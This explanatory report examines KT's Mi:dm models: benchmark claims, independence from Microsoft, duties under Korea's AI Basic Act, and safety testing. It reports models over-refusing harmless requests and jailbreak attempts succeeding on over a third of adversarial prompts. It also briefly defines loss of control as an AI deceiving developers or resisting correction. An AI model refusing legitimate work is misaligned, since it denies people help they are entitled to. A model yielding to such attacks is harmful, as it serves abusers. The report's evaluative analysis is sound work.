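The lead on society and culture is what KT set out to achieve, but three of the four tests behind that average are KT's own. KT therefore decided what counts as knowing Korea, and could adjust its training to match. It developed one of the tests, Ko-Sovereign, with Korean studies scholars at Korea University, which improves the questions but doesn't reduce the conflict of interest. The best evidence is the fourth test, HAERAE, which is public. Mi:dm leads Qwen by 13 points on it, almost as much as in the average, so the advantage doesn't seem to come only from KT's choice of tests.

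The reasoning average is less reliable. The published figures match the average of only three of the four tests in that group, and one of the three, LogicKor, uses a 10-point scale while the others use percentages. Mi:dm's lead on LogicKor, 8.6 to 6.4, therefore hardly affects the average. Converting LogicKor to a percentage and counting all four tests reverses the published order, with Mi:dm at 71.8 and Qwen at 70.3. Qwen is still clearly better at maths in Korean, scoring 64.5 on the HRM8K test against Mi:dm's 52.9.

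KT also had three people score answers without knowing which model had written them. Mi:dm scored 89.5 on open questions, many of them about Korea, and Qwen scored 74.3. KT counted only results on which the evaluators consistently agreed, which may have removed some closer cases.

Overall, Mi:dm 2.0 did better on questions about Korea than Qwen, a somewhat larger foreign model, but worse on general knowledge in English. This supports KT's argument for customers whose questions are about Korea. The advantage matters less to a company that wants help with engineering or programming.

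### How independent Mi:dm is

On its web page for the *믿:음 2.0 Technical Report*, KT describes Mi:dm 2.0 as a model developed with its own technology. This is true of the model's core, since KT designed the architecture and trained the original 8-billion-parameter model from scratch.

KT trained Mi:dm 2.0 on Nvidia H100 processors in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Training the Base model took 1.74 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. As a rough estimate, a thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five days. This is a modest amount of computing, and KT could probably have rented it elsewhere.

 

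This dependence is weaker than SOTA K's reliance on OpenAI. Microsoft could refuse to rent machines to KT for its next model, but it cannot take back this one, whose weights anyone can download and run.

KT used unnamed language models, which it called "high-performance", to write many of the example requests and answers that taught Mi:dm to follow instructions. If those models were foreign, Mi:dm learned some of its behaviour from the models it was meant to replace.

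KT's claim to independence also failed to persuade the government. In 2025 KT bid for a place in the state's programme to develop sovereign foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Digital Today reported that KT did not get past the preliminary round, while rivals did. One of them was SK Telecom, the country's largest carrier, which in December 2025 unveiled A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model built under the programme, according to SK Telecom (2025).

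Digital Today's account gives no reason for the rejection. The Microsoft partnership is one possible explanation, since KT was asking for sovereign AI money while preparing to sell a model based on GPT-4o. Another is scale, because the Mi:dm that KT had just released was far smaller than what SK Telecom went on to build.

### Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro among Korean models

KT's next model, Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro, came out in December 2025 with 32 billion parameters. It can work through a problem step by step before answering, accepts documents of up to 128,000 tokens, and handles Japanese and Chinese as well as Korean and English. In March 2026 KT published a comparison with models from LG, Naver, Upstage and Alibaba, all with step-by-step reasoning switched on:

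| Model | Parameters in billions (used per token) | KMMLU | KoBALT (Korean linguistics) | Ko-Sovereign comprehension (KT's test) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | τ²-Bench Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 236 (23) | 77.9 | 61.9 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 74 |
| Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro (KT) | 32 (32) | 76.9 | 57.9 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 89 |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (Naver) | 32 (32) | 74.8 | 49.9 | 68.0 | 68.3 | 87 |
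| Solar Open (Upstage) | 102 (12) | 72.6 | 48.9 | 63.5 | 72.8 | 48 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) | 30.5 (3.3) | 72.4 | 40.1 | 59.5 | 79.0 | 28 |

On these figures, Mi:dm was probably the second-best Korean model in the group, behind K-EXAONE. Its lead over K-EXAONE on Korean comprehension comes from KT's own test, and K-EXAONE did better on the public KoBALT test.

KT stressed how much smaller its model is. Mi:dm needs less memory, so a customer can run it on fewer processors. Its size does less to lower the cost of each answer, because K-EXAONE does less arithmetic per token despite being seven times larger. K-EXAONE is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

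The τ²-Bench Telecom score is impressive but narrow. The test simulates telephone customer support in which both the AI agent and the customer can use tools, and KT had trained Mi:dm on simulated conversations of this kind, including some about telecoms. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on computer tasks, Mi:dm scored 3 and K-EXAONE scored 23. Good telecom support is useful to a telephone company, but the τ²-Bench score is weak evidence that Mi:dm can do other companies' work.

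KT's human evaluation shows more clearly where local knowledge helps. Some rival models mistranslated the Korean term for an official in the prosecution service as "prosecutor" and the term for confiscation as "restitution". Mi:dm made fewer mistakes of this kind, which could cause serious problems in a contract or court document.

There has been little outside testing. *Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, has no score for the model on the firm's current index because KT offers no public interface for it. It also classes the model as proprietary, a step back from the open weights of Mi:dm 2.0. Opper's *Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro*, which draws on Artificial Analysis' earlier results, ranks the model 268th of 525 worldwide.

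### Mi:dm in late 2026

KT has since turned Mi:dm into more products. In June 2026 안 reported in *[단독] "사람처럼 듣고 말하는 AI"…KT, '믿:음 K 옴니 모델' 개발* (2026) that KT had built a version that handles images and speech as well as text. In August KT began selling a server that combines Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro with a Korean AI chip, according to 이데일리's *KT, 국산 NPU에 자체 LLM '믿음K 2.5 프로' 탑재 제품 출시* (2026). The server is KT's most complete answer so far to the sovereignty objection, because customers can own it and run it without Azure or an American model.

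KT chose a rival's model as the main one for its own consumer service, which reflects less well on Mi:dm. The service is part of "AI for All", a science ministry project, and sends each request to one of five Korean models. Lee Jin-hyung, who runs KT's AX business unit, said the main one would be Upstage's Solar, as 서 reported in *KT "'모두의 AI'로 검색·쇼핑·공공 연결…국산 AI 5종 최적 활용"* (2026). KT's own model would handle multimodal requests, which mix text with images or sound. Upstage is a partner in the project, so KT may not have chosen Solar on quality alone.

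Lee was speaking in September, before KT's newest model, Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro, was ready. It has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token, and it accepts about 256,000 tokens at once. KT planned to release it at the end of October and said it generates Korean 30% faster than competitors such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, according to 안 in *KT, 1200억 파라미터 '믿음 K 3.0 프로' 이달 출시* (2026). KT also hopes to finish a specialised legal model this year, which would build on one of Mi:dm's strengths.

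By 13 November the new model was available on OpenRouter, an American marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. KT charges $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens, as 서 reported in *업스테이지 이어 KT도 '오픈라우터' 입성…국산 AI 모델 글로벌 진출 확대* (2026). Upstage had listed Solar Pro 4 there in August and said developers used 80 billion tokens of it in the first three days. On 30 November KT presented Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro in Korea and planned to launch it by the end of the year, according to 이데일리's *KT, 추론·코딩 성능 강화한 자체 AI 신모델 연내 출시* (2026). If the model is as good as KT hopes, KT could start by using it for some of the tasks it now uses Solar for.

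## What KT's leaders have said and done about AI safety and regulation

KT's public statements on AI safety have come mostly from its responsible AI unit rather than its chief executives. Kim Young-shub's best-known speeches on AI were about speed and sovereignty, and Park Yoon-young's have been about investment and infrastructure. Neither man is known for a position on AI safety or South Korea's AI Basic Act, though either may have discussed them at less prominent events.

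*KT, 'AX 플랫폼 컴퍼니' 선언···보안·AI 인프라 투자 확대* (정, 2026) reported that Park promised heavy spending on security at his first press conference. That money is for protecting KT's systems from attackers, which is a different problem from a model giving dangerous answers. Park had a good opportunity to discuss the Act on 23 July 2026, when the heads of the three mobile carriers met Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, whose ministry enforces it. Speaking to reporters afterwards, he offered to be first to join a government trial of "physical AI", meaning robots and the networks that serve them. In iNews24's account, he also took questions on satellites, a streaming merger and a tax audit. The account includes no remark from him on AI safety or the Act, although the reporters chose most of the subjects.

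Bae Soon-min, who became KT's Chief Responsible AI Officer in 2024 and left around the time Park took over, said far more. In GSMA's interview *Advancing Responsible AI*, she called responsible AI a "trust engine" that lets a company innovate faster, because customers adopt AI more readily when they believe it is safe. This is a good commercial argument for preventing harms that customers notice, but it gives KT less reason to spend money on preventing rare harms or harms to people who aren't its customers.

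Bae, the executive responsible for checking KT's models, also ran the AI Future Lab and had helped to build Mi:dm 2.0, whose technical report lists Bae as a co-author.

### The pledges and the release board

KT made its main commitments within eight months, all under Kim. It adopted five principles in March 2024, founded the Responsible AI Center in April, and in May joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a voluntary statement on responsible development. Microsoft, Samsung Electronics and Anthropic also joined the pledge. In October KT published its first responsible AI report, which lists Bae's team as its producers and has no message from the chief executive.

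The principles are accountability, sustainability, transparency, reliability and inclusivity. Most are so broad that it would be hard to show KT had broken them. The main exception is a rule under accountability that AI must not make the final decision on matters that affect human life.

The October report also requires KT to postpone the release of any system it judges to be high-risk and easy to misuse until it has reduced the risk. Bae later described the process. Each product team appoints a responsible AI officer and completes an impact assessment and a safety evaluation. The system then goes through a review before deployment, and a Deployment Safety Board brings top executives into the critical decisions.

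The board therefore appears to be the body that can stop a release. It is harder to judge whether it would do so against a business division's wishes, because Bae gave no example of a product it had delayed and did not explain whether she could overrule the other executives. GSMA, a trade association writing about one of its own operators, credits her post with "genuine operational authority". KT also has an outside advisory committee of academics and start-ups, which can challenge the Center's thinking but has no stated power over releases.

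KT rated itself "Advanced", the highest of four levels, in several parts of GSMA's self-assessment. It rated its risk strategy one level lower, and Bae said that to move up, KT needed "proof of effectiveness, not just frameworks". Outsiders have reason to want the same proof, since KT did not report malware it found on its servers in the month it adopted its AI principles.

The exercise did lead to some changes. KT had trained more than 5,300 employees in AI ethics by August 2025 and planned to make the course compulsory for everyone by October. It also began requiring partners that develop or run its AI to sign a pledge to follow its principles.

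### KT's duties under the AI Basic Act

The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and regulates AI in three areas. Only the first clearly affects KT today.

The first is transparency. Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative or high-impact AI, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. AI-generated images, video or audio that people could mistake for real must carry a clear label. Other AI-generated content can carry an invisible one, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). Under the ministry's guidelines, a company that chooses an invisible label must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech.

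The second area is "high-impact" AI, which covers uses in sectors such as energy, transport and finance that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists the operator's duties, which include a plan to protect users, human oversight and records of safety measures. The operator must also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights before launch. In January the government said no Korean service yet fell into this category, which it took to cover only fully automated systems. KT could be affected later, since it sells AI to insurers and has offered it to the state power company.

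The third area covers very powerful models, whose operators must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Mi:dm 2.0 Base took 1.74 × 10²³, about 1/575 of that. The duties apply only if a model above the threshold also uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. The government believed in January that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met these criteria.

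KT's newer models are almost certainly below the threshold too. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token of text. Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro has 12 billion active parameters, so KT would have to train it on about 1,400 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, far more than any developer is known to use.

The ministry can fine a company only after it ignores an order to correct a problem, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which KT takes in as revenue in about half a minute. The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, but it is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. For now, KT's reputation and its customers' contracts probably give it stronger reasons to comply than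 the fines do.

Bae said KT was taking part in government discussions about the law and "helping shape the regulatory landscape". She did not say what KT had asked for. Neither her interview nor KT's technical report on responsible AI includes a position on the grace period.

KT has an interest in a dispute about who must label AI output. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by September 2026, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI. A bill in committee would divide the labelling duty between companies that develop models and companies that use them. KT develops Mi:dm and also sells services that run on models from OpenAI and Upstage, so its duties under the bill could differ from one product to the next.

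### How Mi:dm did in KT's safety tests

KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) sorts risks into 11 categories in three groups:

- **Content safety:** violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness.
- **Social and economic risks:** political and religious neutrality, claims that an AI has feelings or human rights, and advice in sensitive specialist fields.
- **Legal risks and rights:** privacy, illegal or unethical acts, copyright, and weaponization.

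KT wrote Korean test prompts for these categories and compared Mi:dm 2.0 Base with two of LG's Exaone models and a small Llama model from Meta. It also ran two public tests. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Mi:dm 2.0 Base | Exaone 3.5 32B | Exaone 3.5 7.8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts answered safely (KT's test) | 92.4 | 88.6 | 81.5 | 73.5 |
| Harmless requests answered properly (KT's test) | 86.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
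| Attack success rate, lower is better (KT's test) | 36.7 | 40.2 | 49.2 | 41.8 |
| LLM Trustworthiness Benchmark (public) | 83.6 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 72.9 |
| KoBBQ, on social bias (public) | 81.4 | 90.0 | 79.7 | 49.3 |

Mi:dm gave unsafe answers to about 8% of harmful prompts, compared with about 11% for the larger Exaone. But Mi:dm also failed about 13% of harmless requests, while its rivals failed none. It did worst on harmless requests related to violence, sex, self-harm and hate, failing more than one in five. A worried parent or a nurse might well ask such questions. The failure rate for everyday requests should be much lower, because KT chose topics from its risk categories to provoke mistaken refusals.

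KT calls this a natural trade-off for Mi:dm's high safety score, but its own figures don't really support that. The larger Exaone gave safe answers more often than the smaller one and refused no harmless requests, so a model can become safer without becoming less helpful. The three perfect scores may also mean the harmless requests were too easy to show differences between the rivals.

The attack success rate comes from about 30,000 prompts in which the user tries to get around the model's safeguards. About 95% are in Korean, and some 5,000 are multi-turn conversations. Mi:dm gave a harmful answer to more than a third. A determined user who keeps trying would therefore probably succeed, though the rate doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. KT claimed the "strongest robustness among Korean language models", but the only other Korean models it tested were LG's two.

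KT designed these tests, wrote the prompts and ran them on its own model. Mi:dm beat the larger Exaone on two of KT's three tests but lost to it on both public ones. Size explains part of those losses, since the larger Exaone has nearly three times as many parameters as Mi:dm, and Mi:dm beat the smaller Exaone on both public tests. But KT's evidence that Mi:dm is safer than a strong Korean rival comes only from KT's own tests.

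KT objected to the scoring of the LLM Trustworthiness Benchmark, which counts some neutral answers as wrong. By KT's preferred method, 97.6% of Mi:dm's answers were not unsafe. That method may be reasonable, but KT did not publish rivals' results using it.

KT also describes its severity scale inconsistently. In the main text, 0 is safe and higher numbers mean more harmful answers. In the appendix, 1 is the most harmful and 7 is a refusal with an explanation and an alternative. KT counts scores of 1 to 3 as successful attacks, which makes sense only on the appendix's scale. On that scale, 0 means an irrelevant answer, so a model that misunderstands a hostile prompt is counted as resisting it.

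### SafetyGuard and Microsoft's Korean filter

KT also built a separate filter, SafetyGuard, to catch what the model itself lets through. One part checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and another checks the model's answer.

Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it. A filter that checks only the complete text will either delay the reply or let the user read harmful passages first. KT trained SafetyGuard to judge partial answers, checking the accumulated text every 100 characters. It outputs a single token, "safe" or "unsafe", which keeps the delay short.

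To make the filter, KT started from Llama Guard 3, a safety filter that Meta had trained from its Llama 3.1 model. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's leaves the changes that turned Llama into a filter. KT added these changes to a Korean model from the games company NCSoft:

Korean filter = Korean model + (Llama Guard 3 − Llama 3.1)

It then trained the result on 29,547 partial Korean texts. So SafetyGuard is partly American in origin, but Meta cannot withdraw it because KT holds the weights and has released this part of it openly.

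KT measured the filters with the F1 score, which combines the share of blocked answers that were harmful with the share of harmful answers that were blocked. A perfect score is 100.

| Filter | KT's test, full text | KT's test, during writing | Public test, full text | Public test, during writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGuard | 98.4 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Kanana Safeguard (Kakao) | 93.5 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 73.9 |
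| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 82.1 | 85.6 | 83.3 | 86.5 |

KT has better evidence for SafetyGuard than for Mi:dm, because SafetyGuard's lead over Kakao's filter is larger on the public test than on KT's own. SafetyGuard is also almost as accurate on partial text as on complete text.

The scores would look less impressive in a live service, where most answers are harmless. In both tests, half the examples are harmful. Suppose a filter correctly classifies 98% of harmful answers and 98% of harmless ones, and one answer in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 answers, it would block 98 of the 100 harmful ones and about 2,000 harmless ones. KT trained SafetyGuard on extra harmless examples to limit such mistakes, but it would need figures from real use to show how well that worked.

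KT used the same expertise to improve the Korean version of Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety filter. KT led the work on the Korean data, the labelling rules and the tuning, and reported that the filter's F1 score rose by 49.05% on internal tests. It didn't give the starting score, but F1 cannot exceed 100, so the old score must have been 67 or lower, which means Microsoft's filter had been handling Korean badly. The partnership gave Microsoft local knowledge it lacked and a customer for its cloud.

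### The 2026 benchmarks

KT has since helped build two public safety tests. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that translated English tests miss harms that depend on local institutions, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposit that many Korean tenants pay instead of monthly rent. Researchers from KT, Microsoft, the government's AI Safety Institute and other organisations wrote 5,500 test cases for ten countries, and two native speakers reviewed the cases for each country.

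Each country has 450 hostile prompts and 100 ordinary requests that contain a cultural mistake, such as name tags in red ink for a Korean event. Ten leading models gave unsafe answers to an average of 52.8% of the Korean hostile prompts, compared with 34.5% of the American ones. Only the prompts for the United Arab Emirates had a higher average rate than Korea's. Rates for individual models ranged from 4.9% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 99.1% for Mistral Large 3.

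These results support KT's view that Korea needs its own safety tests, but they don't show that a model with more Korean knowledge is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 89% of the Korean cultural mistakes, the most of the ten, but still gave unsafe answers to 61.8% of the Korean attacks.

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 local models, three from each country except the United States. Several models with low attack success rates often gave irrelevant or incoherent replies instead of refusing, so they appeared safe partly because they failed to understand the prompts. KT's 2025 attack test has the same weakness because its published rate does not separate irrelevant answers from refusals.

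KT built the second test, *KSAFE-MM*, with Korea University (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026). It combines images with text in 14,135 samples and uses KT's 11 risk categories. A research centre run by KT and the university paid for half the work. On the Korean-specific part, Naver's HyperCLOVA X Think had the lowest attack success rate of 12 models, at 10.4%, but it refused 51% of prompts. SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 VL Light refused only 2% and gave harmful answers to 43%. The models that refused most on KSAFE-MM also tended to refuse harmless requests on another test, a problem KT had also found in Mi:dm.

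Park Jae-hyung, who heads KT's Frontier AI Lab, expects KSAFE-MM to become the leading standard for AI safety in Korean, according to Kim (2026), in *KT Unveils AI Safety Benchmark Reflecting Korean Culture*. Neither the KSAFE-MM paper nor the XL-SafetyBench paper includes results for Mi:dm. KSAFE-MM left it out because the test needs a model that can read images, and KT developed such a version of Mi:dm only in 2026. XL-SafetyBench has a text-only test and includes models from SK Telecom, LG and Upstage. Publishing Mi:dm's score on that test would be an easy way for KT to answer doubts about its own tests.

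### Catastrophic risks and AI agents

KT's programme is mainly about harmful content and legal compliance. The category closest to catastrophic risk is weaponization, which covers firearms, cyberattacks, sabotage of infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. KT noted that OpenAI handles catastrophic risks separately, but it grouped weaponization with privacy and copyright. In that group, Mi:dm answered 94.1% of harmful prompts safely and had an attack success rate of 40.8%. KT published results only for the group as a whole, so readers cannot tell how often Mi:dm helped with weapons requests.

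Neither of KT's two responsible AI reports has a category or a test for loss of control, in which an AI system deceives its developers, resists correction or pursues aims that nobody gave it. This omission is defensible for a model of Mi:dm's size, which is much weaker than the leading models. It fits less well with KT's forecast in October 2024 that artificial general intelligence, which it described as exceeding human intelligence, would emerge "in the near future". KT's release process has no special step for such a system.

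AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, are a more immediate problem for KT. 박 (2026) reported in *"말 한마디면 알아서 척척"…KT ‘모두의 AI’ 12월 출격* that KT's "AI for All" service, due in December 2026, will compare information for users and help them make bookings and applications. An agent can do damage in response to a harmless request, for example by booking the wrong thing or sending personal data to the wrong place. Neither KT's 2025 tests nor XL-SafetyBench would catch this, because both score only written answers.

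In July 2026, KT took part in talks on trust in AI agents at a United Nations summit in Geneva (박, 2026, *KT, UN·ITU 주관 행사서 책임감 있는 AI 논의*). In September, Choi Jae-woong, an executive in the AX division, said that even a thousand agents are useless if nobody can trust them. He advised companies to have a person approve each action at first (서, 2026, *최재웅 KT 상무 "AI 격차 데이터에서 발생…온톨로지로 실행형 AI 구현"*). Choi was mainly concerned with wrong answers in areas like loan decisions and billing, but human approval would also limit the damage from an agent that misbehaves for other reasons.

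김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that critics say the law lacks adequate procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident. KT would therefore be wise to apply Choi's advice to its own consumer service, at least for bookings that cost money and applications that are hard to undo.
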